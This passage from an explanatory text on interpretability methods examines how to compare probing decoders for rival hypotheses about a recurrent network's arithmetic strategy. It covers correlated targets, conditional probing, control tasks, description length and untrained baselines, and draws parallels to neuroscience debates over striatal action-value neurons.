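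The last row matters for the opposite inference because a network running the recursive strategy has to store unfinished results, and a decoder can use them to estimate the running total. An r of 0.80 for the cumulative target would therefore be weak evidence that a network keeps a running total. The low score for the recursive target is stronger evidence against the recursive strategy, since a decoder should be able to read the current recursive result from a network that relied on it, at least if the network stored it in linear form.

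These estimates assume that r was calculated over all steps of all expressions together. Averaging a separate r for each expression would give different figures, as would an unusual way of sampling the brackets. Anyone with the test expressions could run both procedures on them and compute the actual correlation.

### The same targets on different expressions

The correlation between the targets depends on which inputs are used. Running both procedures on four expressions and calculating r over the steps of each expression gives very different values.

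| Expression | Correlation between the two results |
|---|---|
| ((((3 - 1) - -5) - 4) - 2) | 1.00 |
| (3 + (1 + (-2 + (4 + 3)))) | 0.89 |
| (3 + (4 - (5 + (1 + -3)))) | 0.19 |
| (5 - ((2 - 3) + 7)) | -0.08 |

The first expression is fully left-branching. Both procedures hold 0 through the four opening brackets, then move to 3, 2, 7, 3 and 1 as they read the five numbers, with no changes at other symbols. All the opening brackets come before the first number, so the recursive strategy only ever stores zeros and plus signs. When a bracket closes, the strategy adds the bracket's value to 0, which leaves the result unchanged. The mode also equals the recursive sign at every step. The correct values on such expressions therefore can't distinguish the hypotheses, however accurate the decoder is.

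The second and third expressions have identical brackets but very different correlations, because the numbers and operators matter too. Across many expressions with these brackets and random numbers that average 0, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.32 if plus and minus are equally common. If every operator is plus, the positive and negative cases no longer cancel, and the correlation is about 0.73. A test set balanced for nesting could still contain highly correlated targets if most of its operators were plus.

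Both strategies predict the cumulative decoders' success on left-branching expressions. Fully right-branching expressions are much better for comparing the hypotheses, because with nine numbers and random operators, the formula gives a correlation of only about 0.18 between the targets. The cumulative strategy also fitted worst on these expressions, but a low score for the cumulative target could still be higher than the score for its rival. The relevant comparison is therefore between the two decoders on right-branching expressions alone.

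Two decoders can also give different predictions on a left-branching expression, where their correct answers are the same, because of how they were fitted to other expressions. Suppose a state holds the exact running total, and a researcher fits both decoders to expressions with mixed structures. The cumulative decoder outputs the total, while the recursive decoder outputs about 0.27 times the total because that is the best linear estimate over the mixed set. When the correct value for both is 7, they predict 7 and 1.9. Both have an r of 1 on this expression, but the mean squared error is 0 for the cumulative decoder and large for the recursive one.

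### Choosing inputs on which the hypotheses disagree

The obvious remedy is to compare the decoders where their targets are only weakly correlated, much as Khanzadeh and colleagues chose interventions on which their candidates disagreed. For the bracketed sums, a researcher could keep only the steps inside brackets that follow an operator. If plus and minus signs are equally common, the correlation between the two results on those steps should be close to 0. A decoder that had been estimating the recursive result from the running total would lose that advantage.

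A decoder fitted to expressions in which the rival variables are correlated may learn to rely on the wrong variable. If so, its accuracy will drop on expressions in which they are uncorrelated. But the state might also contain the right variable, which the decoder did not use because the wrong one was easier to read. The researcher can check for this by fitting a new decoder to expressions in which the variables are uncorrelated.

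Even when two procedures' current results are uncorrelated, a value that one procedure stores can still correlate with the other's result. After the 2 in (5 - (2 - 3)), the recursive strategy's current result is 2 and its stored result is 5, while the running total is 3. Over many expressions of this form, with plus and minus equally common, the current result has no correlation with the running total at this step. But a decoder could still use the stored first number to predict the running total with an r of about 0.71, because that number accounts for half of the total's variance. A researcher should therefore report the correlations among all the variables that either procedure keeps, including those on the stacks.

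The selected inputs may also be unrepresentative. The GRUs made much larger errors on fully right-branching expressions, so a comparison restricted to those expressions would test the network where it performs worst. If the network uses different strategies for different structures, the result may not apply to the expressions that the researcher left out.

### Decoding B after accounting for A

A researcher who can't choose uncorrelated inputs can ask what the hidden state adds to a prediction of B that already uses A. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, propose training two decoders. One receives a baseline together with the network's state, and the other receives the baseline with zeros in place of the state. The measure is the difference:

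gain = accuracy(baseline and state) - accuracy(baseline alone)

To compare rival hypotheses, we would use the correct value of A as the baseline. If the state contains only A and unrelated noise, the gain for B is 0, because the baseline already gives the decoder A without the noise.

In the earlier mixture example, the targets had a correlation of 0.5 and a decoder for A scored 0.85 in every network. A decoder for B that is given only A reaches an r of 0.50. Adding the noisy network's state leaves r at 0.50, while adding the state of the network that blends A and B raises it to about 0.66. The researcher should then repeat the test in reverse to see what the state adds about A when the decoder already has B.

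Hewitt and colleagues designed the method for a different comparison. Researchers often ask whether a language model's hidden state predicts a word's part of speech better than a vector that identifies the word without its context. If the state holds only what the context reveals, such as whether "run" is a noun or a verb in a particular sentence, it could score below the word vector despite containing information the vector lacks. Giving the word vector to both decoders means the state no longer has to duplicate that vector's information.

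The choice of method changed some of their results. In ELMo, a language model with two context-sensitive layers, subtracting the word vector's score from the state's score suggested that information about part of speech fell from 0.20 bits in the first layer to 0.16 in the second. With conditional probing, it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. In RoBERTa, a transformer with 12 such layers, conditional probing showed that information missing from the word vector persisted into deeper layers, whereas subtraction showed a decline. For named entities and sentiment in RoBERTa, the two methods showed the same pattern.

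A positive gain doesn't prove that the network runs B. If the network's state contained a copy of the last number read, it would produce a gain for the recursive result even after the decoder received the running total. The researcher can add recent symbols to the baseline, but has no natural place to stop. Both targets are functions of the input, so a powerful enough decoder that received the whole input could compute either one, and the gain would always be 0. Hewitt and colleagues avoid this by measuring only the information that a limited class of decoders can use, which makes the result depend on the class. With linear decoders, a state that held the square of A could improve the prediction of B simply because the baseline contained A but not its square.

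Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that encoders, which predict the network's activity from a set of features, are more useful than decoders for comparing rival sets. An encoder shows how much of the activity each set explains, whereas two sets could be equally decodable even though one explains much more. But correlation affects encoders too, since B will explain some of the activity that A produces. An encoder must include both variables to show what each explains beyond the other. Ivanova and colleagues also warn that a more complex set of features will probably fit better regardless of what the network represents. The recursive strategy's full set of stored results would have this advantage over a single running total.

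### Neurons that seem to represent value

A decades-old line of research on decision-making shows how misleading correlated variables can be, and how simulations can expose the problem. In a typical experiment, an animal repeatedly chooses between two actions that bring rewards with different probabilities. One theory holds that the animal keeps an action value for each, which is an estimate of the reward it brings. After each choice, the estimate for the chosen action moves towards the reward received:

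new value = old value + α × (reward - old value)

The learning rate α is between 0 and 1. The policy, which is the probability of choosing each action, depends on the difference between the two values. An animal could also learn a policy from its rewards without estimating any values. These two rival procedures produce similar behaviour, and their variables are correlated.

Many studies reported neurons in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, that represent action values. Researchers usually predicted a neuron's activity from the estimated values of both actions, and classified it as an action-value neuron if exactly one of those values had a statistically significant effect. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, applied this test to simulated neurons whose true role they knew. Some represented an action value, some represented the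 policy of a simulated learner that never computed values, and some were unrelated to the task, with firing rates that drifted at random.

| Simulated neurons | Classified as action-value neurons by the usual test | Classified by the revised test |
|---|---|---|
| Action value | 42% | 32% |
| Policy | 38% | 5% |
| Random drift | 42% | 0.2% |

The usual test barely separates these hypotheses. A positive result is only about 1.1 times as likely for an action-value neuron as for a policy neuron, and no more likely than for a drifting neuron.

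The policy neurons pass the test because the policy depends on both values, with opposite signs. Each effect is noisy, so often only one is statistically significant, and the test then treats the undetected one as absent. Including the animal's choice in the analysis barely helped, leaving 36% of the policy neurons misclassified.

Neurons whose firing rates drift can also pass the test, because action values change slowly as an animal learns, and two unrelated slow changes often rise or fall together over a few hundred trials. Standard significance tests treat the trials as independent, so they underestimate how often this happens. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein reproduced the effect by comparing recordings from unrelated experiments with simulated action values. The test classified 36% of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats as action-value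 neurons. Running more trials doesn't solve the problem, because it reduces errors from noise within trials but not from drift.

In the revised test, the reward probabilities vary randomly from trial to trial, and a cue indicates which pair applies, so the probabilities can't drift along with a neuron's activity. The analysis uses the sum and difference of the two probabilities as its variables, which are uncorrelated if the probabilities have equal variances. A policy neuron should respond only to the difference, while an action-value neuron should respond to both. A positive result on this test is about six times as likely for an action-value neuron as for a policy neuron.

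For existing recordings, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein propose a permutation test of whether a neuron's activity is more strongly related to the action values from its own session than to those from other sessions. In simulations, the test identified 29% of action-value neurons and about 10% of drifting neurons, the rate expected by chance. In recordings from the rat basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum, the test reduced the share of apparent action-value neurons from 32% to 3.6%. They conclude that the claim about the striatum still needs a proper test, not that it is false. They add that no analysis can rule out every alternative variable.

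### The reply, and what carries over to networks

Several researchers whose earlier results were in question reanalysed their data. Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, used recordings from eight areas of the rat brain and three of the monkey brain. They first simulated neurons whose drift matched the recorded neurons' drift. The simplest test classified just over 10% of the simulated neurons as action-value neurons, compared with the 5% expected by chance. This excess over chance was much smaller than in the random-drift simulations, so its size depends on how strongly the actual neurons drift.

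With the permutation test, they still found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in several areas, including parts of the striatum. They also argue that this test can be too strict because their sessions had similar sequences of reward probabilities. Action values from one session were therefore often correlated with those from another, so the test might miss a true action-value neuron. Other tests, which kept the amount of drift in the recorded activity but randomised its timing, detected significant signals in every rat brain area except one part of the striatum.

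Their results on policy fit a simple account less well, because many neurons that responded to an action value also responded to the sum of the values, the difference or both. Depending on the brain area, between 0% and 22.7% of the neurons that responded to an action value responded to action value alone. Shin and colleagues conclude that most areas contain mixtures of these signals in varying proportions. Results from monkeys were similar, and drift could not explain them because the values in those experiments varied randomly between trials. The reanalysis is stronger evidence that value signals are present than that particular neurons represent one variable and not its rivals.

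A later mouse experiment added an intervention by stimulating dopamine neurons during a task. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (2025) reports recordings from 5,109 units across the striatum during the task and concludes that the stimulation was sufficient to create action-value representations in some striatal neurons. This is evidence about what causes the activity, but calling the activity an action value still depends on comparing it with values estimated from a learning model.

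Drift is less of a danger in the arithmetic experiment than for a decoder fitted to one long text or a few sequences, because the test set contained 5,000 separate expressions and accidental trends would mostly average out. But each nine-number expression contributes 33 steps, and both the hidden state and the targets change gradually or stay constant for several steps, so treating all 165,000 steps as independent would greatly overstate the precision of r.

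A researcher can run the same kind of permutation test on a network by pairing the hidden states from each expression with the targets from another expression that has the same brackets and operators but different numbers, then fitting and scoring the decoders again. Any accuracy that remains comes from the structure of the expressions instead of the values computed from their numbers. The test won't separate the running total from the recursive result, since both change with the numbers. To separate them, the researcher needs to run the same decoders on networks trained to follow each strategy, for example by training some to output the running total at every step and others to output the recursive result. The resulting gaps in accuracy would provide estimates for both terms of the likelihood ratio, although these networks may store the intermediate values more plainly than a network trained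 only on final answers.

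## When one variable is easier to decode than the other

Suppose a recurrent network does no arithmetic, and its hidden state keeps only the first number of each bracketed sum. The cumulative strategy keeps that number in its running total to the end, but the recursive strategy sets it aside whenever a bracket opens after an operator. For sums of nine numbers, under the same assumptions as the earlier estimates, a linear decoder would reach an r of about 0.44 for the cumulative target and 0.19 for the recursive one. If the state kept only the last number read, these values would be 0.04 and 0.19. Decoding accuracy would therefore favour the cumulative strategy in the first network and the recursive strategy in the second, even though neither network uses either strategy.

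A gap in accuracy can therefore come from the targets themselves or from the choice of decoder. Researchers have developed several corrections for this, but mostly for judging a single target, and they work less well for comparing two.

### Scale and number of values

Raw squared errors are not comparable when one target varies more than the other. In a nine-number sum, the running total includes about twice as many numbers on average as the recursive result. If the integers from -10 to 10 are equally common, always guessing 0 gives a mean squared error of about 170 for the running total and 83 for the recursive result. An error of 61 then corresponds to an r of 0.80 for the running total but only 0.52 for the recursive result.

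One solution is to divide by the error of an uninformed decoder. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) does this by shuffling the targets, training the decoder again, and averaging over ten shuffles:

error reduction = 1 - (error on real targets / error on shuffled targets)

This is close to r² when the errors are squared, the decoder is linear and there is plenty of data. The correlations in the arithmetic experiment therefore already account for the difference in range.

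Rescaling doesn't remove every effect of range. If a network stored both results with the same amount of noise, the one that varied more would have the higher r. With a noise variance of 20, for example, r would be 0.95 for the running total and 0.90 for the recursive result. This difference is far too small to explain the reported gap.

For a variable with a few possible values, the baseline depends on how many there are and how common each one is. The mode has two values, but it is always plus until the first operator and again at the end, so the decoder should be compared with always guessing plus rather than guessing at random. In nine-number sums, always guessing plus would be right at about 60% of steps. The mode decoder's accuracy of 93% is well above that.

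### Closeness to the answer

The arithmetic network computes its answer as a weighted sum of the final hidden state, so its output layer is a linear decoder. If the network has learned the task, a linear decoder can therefore recover the answer from the final state, whichever procedure the network uses.

Both targets end at the answer, but the running total reaches it at the last number, before the remaining brackets close. In a fully right-branching sum of nine numbers, the running total equals the answer for the last nine of the 33 steps, and the recursive result equals it for only the last two. Training guarantees only that the answer is readable at the final step. But a network that changes its state gradually could hold something close to the answer a few steps earlier, which would raise the score for the running total more than the score for the recursive result. A researcher can check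 for this by scoring both decoders only on the steps before the last number.

Training puts no similar pressure on stored values. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* notes that a classifier has to make its classes linearly separable in its final layer, but not in earlier ones. A recurrent network could likewise store an outer result in a nonlinear form and convert it when the bracket closes. A linear decoder would then find the running total but miss the stored value, even if the network used both.

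In principle, a system can compute with values that no linear decoder can read. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, give the example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. They add that it is generally too slow for practical use, and suggest that similar constraints may push networks towards simpler formats.

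### Simple variables take up more of the state

Networks also represent some variables more strongly than others that they compute equally well. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 binary inputs at once. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd or even. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new examples.

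The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained. The easy feature explained more than 50% and the hard one about 5%, although the network used both in the same way, each to produce one of its two outputs.

The difference arose partly because the network learned the easy feature first. When the researchers trained it on the hard feature first, the difference shrank but didn't disappear. The rest arose because a network can compute a complex feature in several ways, which leave different patterns in the hidden state. For example, to compute whether exactly one of two inputs is 1, it can check that at least one is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it can check separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs, the difference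 vanished.

A feature with less variance isn't always harder to decode. In this network, a linear decoder could read both features perfectly, because the output layer did. Lower variance can reduce accuracy when there is noise or too little data to fit the decoder well. Suppose the easy feature lies along a direction in the state with a variance of 50, the hard feature lies along another with a variance of 5, and each direction also has noise with a variance of 2. The decoders would reach an r of about 0.98 for the easy feature and 0.85 for the hard one.

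Less variance also doesn't mean that the network uses a feature less. Lampinen and colleagues shifted the hidden state along each feature's direction and found that they could reverse the network's answers about that feature without changing its answers about the other. The hard feature needed a smaller shift.

Researchers can't simply correct for complexity, because the bias doesn't always run in the same direction. Image networks with shortcut connections between layers represented shape more strongly than colour, even though they learned colour faster. Some simple networks showed a slight bias towards the harder feature when a common training method was combined with randomly switching off units. Features also accounted for more variance if they were common in the training data, came early in the output, or had many possible values.

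For the bracketed sums, neither result is obviously simpler. The running total requires no resets or stored results, but it includes more numbers, and each number's sign can depend on several earlier operators. The mode is a clearer case because, like the hard feature, it depends on whether a count is odd or even, so a bias towards simple variables would not explain its high decoding accuracy.

Interventions can have the same bias. As Lampinen and colleagues point out, researchers usually intervene on variables they have already found by decoding or a similar analysis. A successful intervention on a strongly represented variable therefore doesn't rule out other variables. A strong enough intervention may even hide what another variable contributes.

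### A decoder that finds too much

In a second experiment, Lepori and colleagues compared decoders on a variable that the network did not need. They trained a transformer on two tasks, giving it three numbers, a, b and c, and a marker that indicated the task. The first task required a modulo 29 and b modulo 31, so c was irrelevant. The second required a modulo 29 and c modulo 23, so b was irrelevant.

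Linear and nonlinear decoders both had high accuracy on the two variables each task required, but only the nonlinear decoders also reliably recovered the irrelevant variable. The interchange intervention results matched those of the linear decoders, since only the required variables affected the answer as predicted.

Disabling parts of the network gave similar results. When the researchers disabled the weights they had identified for b modulo 31, accuracy fell to 3.2% on the first task, but only to 28.1% on the second, which didn't need that variable. Disabling the weights for c modulo 23 left accuracy at 48% on the first task and 4.8% on the second. Disabling those for the shared variable reduced accuracy on both tasks to about 4%. Disabling the weights for b or c also considerably lowered accuracy on the task that didn't need that variable, so the separation was only partial.

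The nonlinear decoders probably computed the irrelevant remainder from traces of the number in the hidden state. With rival hypotheses, a powerful decoder could compute both procedures' variables from the same traces, which would narrow or remove the gap in decoding accuracy. A linear decoder reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. For example, a linear decoder could recover b² from the network that computed a² + b, even though the network didn't use b².

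### Control tasks

In 2019, language model researchers often reported decoding accuracy without checking how much a decoder could achieve by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* and applied it to decoders that predict each word's part of speech from ELMo's hidden states.

- For every distinct word, draw one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random, in proportion to how common each label is.
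- Give the word that label wherever it appears, whatever the context.
- Train a decoder of the same kind on the random labels.
- Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels.

They called the difference selectivity. The random labels have no linguistic pattern, so a decoder can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

| Decoder and layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
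|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The nonlinear decoder gained 0.1 points on the real labels but more than 21 on the random ones. When Hewitt and Liang reduced the decoder's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, accuracy barely changed and selectivity rose to 16.6. The network's first layer gave higher accuracy but its second gave higher selectivity, perhaps because words are harder to recognise in the second layer, so the decoder could rely less on memorising them.

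Control tasks are less useful for comparing two targets. If both targets take the same values equally often, a researcher can use the same control for both, and its score c cancels out:

(accuracy for A - c) - (accuracy for B - c) = accuracy for A - accuracy for B

The correction matters more when the targets differ in how many values they take or how common those values are. It doesn't correct for one target being a simpler function of the input. A control that did so would have to be as complex as the target. For the running total, the control could be a made-up total that flips its mode at a plus instead of a minus. It would use the same numbers and brackets, but computing it wouldn't help the network do its task.

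More recent controls deal with particular shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), decoders predict whether a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning will lead the model to the right answer when researchers patch it in. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a decoder could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 decoders for the main results beat the shuffled control. The average margin was 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect is 1. The shuffled control would also suit the mode, because the mode is easier to guess at the start and end of a sum.

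Selectivity depends on the network as well as the decoder, because a hidden state that makes words easy to recognise also makes random labels easy to learn. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that success on random labels comes only from the decoder. It tested a method that uses prompts instead of a separate decoder, and accuracy on random part-of-speech labels was 74.48%, only 19.80 points below accuracy on the real ones. By this measure the method was less selective than the alternatives, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite.

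### Description length

Two decoders can reach similar accuracy even if one needs far more examples or a far more complicated rule. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) uses a score that accounts for both. The score is the number of bits one person must send to tell another every label when both already have the hidden states.

In the version they call the online code, Alice first sends the labels for 0.1% of the examples without using a decoder. If there are K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits. Alice and Bob then train identical decoders on those examples. Alice uses the decoder's probabilities to send more labels, up to 0.2% of the data, and they train again. They continue with 0.4%, 0.8% and so on until Bob has all the labels. A label to which the decoder gives probability p costs -log₂ p bits:

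total bits = (labels in first block × log₂ K) + sum of -log₂ p over all later labels

If the decoder learns quickly from a few examples, most labels take few bits to send. In the other version, the variational code, the total is the number of bits needed to describe the decoder's weights plus the number needed to send the labels.

Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a nonlinear decoder with two hidden layers. On ELMo's first context-sensitive layer, accuracy was 97.5% for the real labels and 91.9% for the random ones, but the variational code needed 85,000 bits for the real labels and 470,000 for the random ones. The online code needed 96,000 and 515,000. On the layer below, which holds word vectors without context, accuracy was higher for the random labels (96.3% against 93.7%), but the real labels still needed fewer bits (163,000 against 267,000).

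This would help a researcher who used powerful decoders to compare rival hypotheses, because the code would be longer if the decoder had to learn a complicated calculation. But a long code could mean either that the variable is complicated in itself or that the network doesn't compute it. A simple variable that the network doesn't use could have a shorter code than a complex one that it uses.

Scale matters here too. Doubling every value of a numerical target adds one bit per value if the precision stays the same. A fairer comparison is how many bits the state saves compared with sending the values without it. For values with a bell-shaped distribution, the saving per step is:

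bits saved = -½ log₂(1 - r²)

This gives about 1.7 bits for the cumulative result in the arithmetic experiment and 0.2 for the recursive one. These values are the same evidence as the two correlations, in different units. The linear decoders were so small that their description length would be negligible.

### Networks with random weights

Another baseline is an untrained network with the same structure. The researcher gives the weights random values, runs the same expressions through the network, and fits new decoders for both targets. If the cumulative target is easier simply because of how the inputs and the architecture work, the untrained network should show a gap too. What training added is:

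(A - B in the trained network) - (A - B in the untrained network)

Decoding accuracy is often surprisingly high even when the network is untrained. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), passing images of handwritten digits through untrained layers reduced a linear decoder's error from 8% to 2%. Hewitt and Liang ran an untrained recurrent network on ELMo's trained word vectors and decoded parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% from ELMo's second layer. In the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, a linear decoder could read the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy before the network was trained.

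In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), researchers decoded chemical properties of 32,054 molecules from a network trained to design drugs. Decoding drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one, and no property scored more than 0.036 higher after training. Yet training had clearly worked, because only the trained network could produce good molecules that chemists could make. The researchers conclude that their decoders could not detect what the network had learned.

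Training can also clearly affect decoding accuracy. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) compares decoders on networks trained on the board game Othello with decoders on a randomised copy. The differences in error rate between trained and randomised networks were significant, and the standard deviations over 100 runs with different random seeds were at most 0.1 percentage points.

Accuracy varies much more between random networks. In *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity* (2019), linear decoders used the activity of simulated recurrent networks with random connections to tell two kinds of stimulus apart. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 86% between networks, about the same as in recordings from real neurons. A researcher should therefore use many untrained networks and compare the gap in the trained network with the range of gaps among the untrained ones.

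Hupkes and colleagues report no untrained baseline for the arithmetic network, though one would take little compute to run. Its main weakness is that a random network with 15 units would probably lose information about early symbols quickly. Training could then make both targets easier to decode just by improving the network's memory, and the running total might benefit more because it includes older numbers. One way to separate out the effect of memory is to randomise less. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses controls that keep one property of the trained weights and randomise the rest. Another way is to use a network trained to repeat the numbers in a sum without evaluating it.

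### Testing the same parts of each hypothesis

Even with a perfect baseline, the comparison is uneven if the researcher tests more of one hypothesis's variables than of the other's. Hupkes and colleagues trained decoders for only three variables.

| Kind of variable | Cumulative strategy | Recursive strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Current result | decoded | decoded |
| Current sign or mode | decoded | not decoded |
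| Stored signs or modes | not decoded | not decoded |
| Stored outer results | none needed | not decoded |

The stored outer results most clearly distinguish the recursive strategy. Hupkes and colleagues did not look for a stack of these results, but judged one unlikely from decoding the current result alone.

The low score for the current result counts against the recursive strategy. But if the network encoded the current result nonlinearly and the outer results linearly, the three decoders would have missed the best evidence for that strategy.

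Whether testing more variables favours a hypothesis depends on what the researcher counts as support. If any success is enough, testing a second variable makes it more likely that the hypothesis will gain support by accident. If every variable has to pass, a second variable makes the hypothesis harder to support. The cumulative strategy met this stricter standard by passing both of its tests, while the recursive strategy failed its only test.

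To test the recursive strategy properly, a researcher could decode the value at the top of the stack, which the next closing bracket will bring back. Because this value overlaps with the running total, the researcher would also have to check that the hidden state predicts it better than the running total alone does. Deeper values need their own decoders. In a fully right-branching sum of nine numbers, the strategy eventually stores seven outer results, seven signs and the current result. A hidden state of 15 numbers has little room for all of them unless it packs several values into one number, which a linear decoder could not unpack.

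Using a more powerful decoder for the stored results might make the test fairer to the recursive strategy, but the decoder might also compute the outer results itself. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, some researchers prefer minimal decoders, so that successful decoding reflects the representation, while others prefer the most expressive ones, because a weak decoder underestimates the information in the representation.

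To compare the two strategies, a researcher could fit decoders of increasing power to every variable of both, in the trained network and in untrained ones. If only a powerful decoder could recover the stored results, and it did so equally well from the untrained networks, the decoder would probably be computing them itself. If a slightly nonlinear decoder could recover them from the trained network but not from the untrained ones, the poor linear score would be much weaker evidence against the recursive strategy.

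## What the network's errors say about its algorithm

Researchers can use a network's errors as evidence about its algorithm without needing a decoder. For example, Li and colleagues' two kinds of permutation network made different errors. Lepori and colleagues' transfer test also relied on behaviour alone.

The recursive and cumulative strategies both give the right value for every bracketed sum, so correct answers don't show which one a network uses. To predict errors from either strategy, a researcher has to add a limit, such as noise, a shallow stack or a memory that fades, and work out which sums it would then get wrong.

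Noise in the stored items would affect the two strategies differently. If the recursive strategy stored a 5 as 5.4, its answer would be off by 0.4. The cumulative strategy stores only modes, so a small disturbance would not change the answer, while a large one would turn a plus into a minus and change the answer by twice the affected number. Hupkes and colleagues point out that because the strategies store different things, different structures should be difficult for each.

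### Both strategies with a shallow stack

Suppose the stack has room for one item, and each new item replaces the old one. If a bracket closes when the stack is empty, the strategy keeps its current values and continues.

The left-branching expression ((((3 - 1) - -5) - 4) - 2) equals 1. The cumulative strategy stores a plus at each of the four opening brackets but keeps only one, which it uses when the bracket closes after the 1. When the next bracket closes, after the -5, no stored plus is left to reset the mode, so it stays at minus. The minus before the 4 then flips the mode to plus, so the strategy adds the 4 instead of subtracting it and ends at 9.

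The recursive strategy also loses three of its four stored items, but they are only zeros and plus signs, so it still reaches 1.

The right-branching expression (3 + (4 - (5 + (1 + -3)))) equals 4, and all its brackets close after the last number. By then the cumulative strategy already has its answer, so the contents of its stack don't matter. The recursive strategy has set aside 3, 4 and 5 but kept only the 5, so it adds the inner result, -2, to 5 and ends at 3.

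| Expression | Correct value | Recursive, one-item stack | Cumulative, one-item stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ((((3 - 1) - -5) - 4) - 2) | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| (3 + (4 - (5 + (1 + -3)))) | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The predictions depend partly on how we define the limit. If an empty stack returned 0 and plus, the cumulative strategy would get both expressions right, because it had stored a plus. But a shallow stack doesn't make the cumulative strategy worse on right-branching expressions under either rule.

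### The mismatch on right-branching expressions

Hupkes and colleagues tested their best GRU on fully left-branching and fully right-branching expressions with nine numbers. It made much larger errors on the right-branching ones, as one would expect if it used the recursive strategy with a shallow stack.

They also tested a tree-structured network, which receives the bracket structure from outside and combines the contents of one bracket at a time. Its errors depended more on the depth of nesting than on the direction of branching, so right-branching expressions are not especially hard for every network that computes recursively. But this network has no stack to overload, because an external program keeps track of the unfinished brackets.

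Like the GRU's answers, the cumulative decoders' predictions were very accurate on left-branching expressions and much less accurate on right-branching ones. High accuracy on left-branching expressions doesn't favour either strategy, because the two targets are identical there. Low accuracy on right-branching expressions counts against the cumulative strategy, which needs only a running total and a current mode to evaluate them. Hupkes and colleagues note that the strategy's stack is crucial for left-branching expressions and irrelevant for right-branching ones.

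The cumulative strategy's target could have the higher decoding accuracy and the strategy could still be wrong in this respect, because the comparison only shows which of the two targets is easier to decode. It doesn't measure whether the better target fits well, or whether it fits where it should under that strategy. But the errors don't simply reverse the result, because the recursive target's low score is still evidence against the recursive strategy.

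A fading memory offers another explanation. In a right-branching expression, the network reads the numbers early and must hold them while it reads the closing brackets. In a left-branching one, many of the brackets come before the first number. Over nine numbers, the cumulative strategy holds each number for an average of 19 further symbols in the right-branching case and 13 in the left-branching case. Suppose the running total loses 1% of its value at every symbol. If the integers from -10 to 10 are equally common, a number has a variance of about 36.7, and the error in the answer is:

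mean squared error = 36.7 × sum over the numbers of (1 - 0.99^t)²

Here t is how many symbols follow each number. The error is about 11.1 for right-branching expressions and 6.2 for left-branching ones, so the cumulative strategy can produce the observed pattern if its total fades. But a network could compensate by scaling up its final answer. Scaling by 15% would reduce the errors to about 2.5 and 2.0, so fading alone probably can't explain a large difference.

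### A stack used only after a minus

Hupkes and colleagues did not explain the mismatch and called for research into which structures and operators are difficult for the network. In her thesis, Hupkes proposes a revision in which a network could start using the stack only when a minus comes before a bracket, instead of storing the mode at every opening bracket, since a plus never changes the mode. This stack would stay nearly empty on left-branching expressions, where each minus applies to a single number and its effect ends at the next closing bracket.

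The revised strategy has to track how far the effect of each minus extends, so it predicts two new variables. One is whether the current symbol is inside the scope of at least one minus. The other is how many brackets must still close before no minus applies.

In (5 - ((2 - 3) + 7)), the first minus applies until the closing bracket right after the 7. The count of brackets opened since that minus and not yet closed goes to 1 at the first opening bracket, 2 at the second, back to 1 when (2 - 3) closes, and 0 at the bracket after the 7. The minus inside (2 - 3) also matters, so the 3 is under two minuses and the strategy adds it.

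Hupkes trained decoders for both variables on GRUs and on LSTMs, another kind of gated recurrent network. She reports that virtually all the networks represented whether a symbol was inside a minus, and plots the accuracies on a scale from 90% to 100%. The decoders predicted the count of remaining brackets with very low error. Other decoders could detect whether a symbol was inside two or more minuses. These results cover many networks, whereas the original comparison used a single GRU.

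Hupkes set all but one of the decoder's weights to 0 and found that a single unit was enough to predict almost perfectly whether a symbol lay inside a minus, in both the best GRU and the best LSTM. Decoders could also read the two new variables from the GRU's gates much more accurately than the mode. She takes this as support for the revision, reasoning that the network would use these variables to compute the mode.

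Hupkes concludes that the plots "confirm" that the network approximates the cumulative strategy with this shortcut, which seems too strong. She devised the revision to explain why left-branching expressions were easy, so the same finding can't also test it. The decoding results are new evidence, but they show only that the variables can be decoded. The thesis reports no intervention on those variables in the arithmetic networks. It also doesn't decode a variable that would favour the original stack, such as the total number of open brackets, which a network with the shortcut would not need to track.

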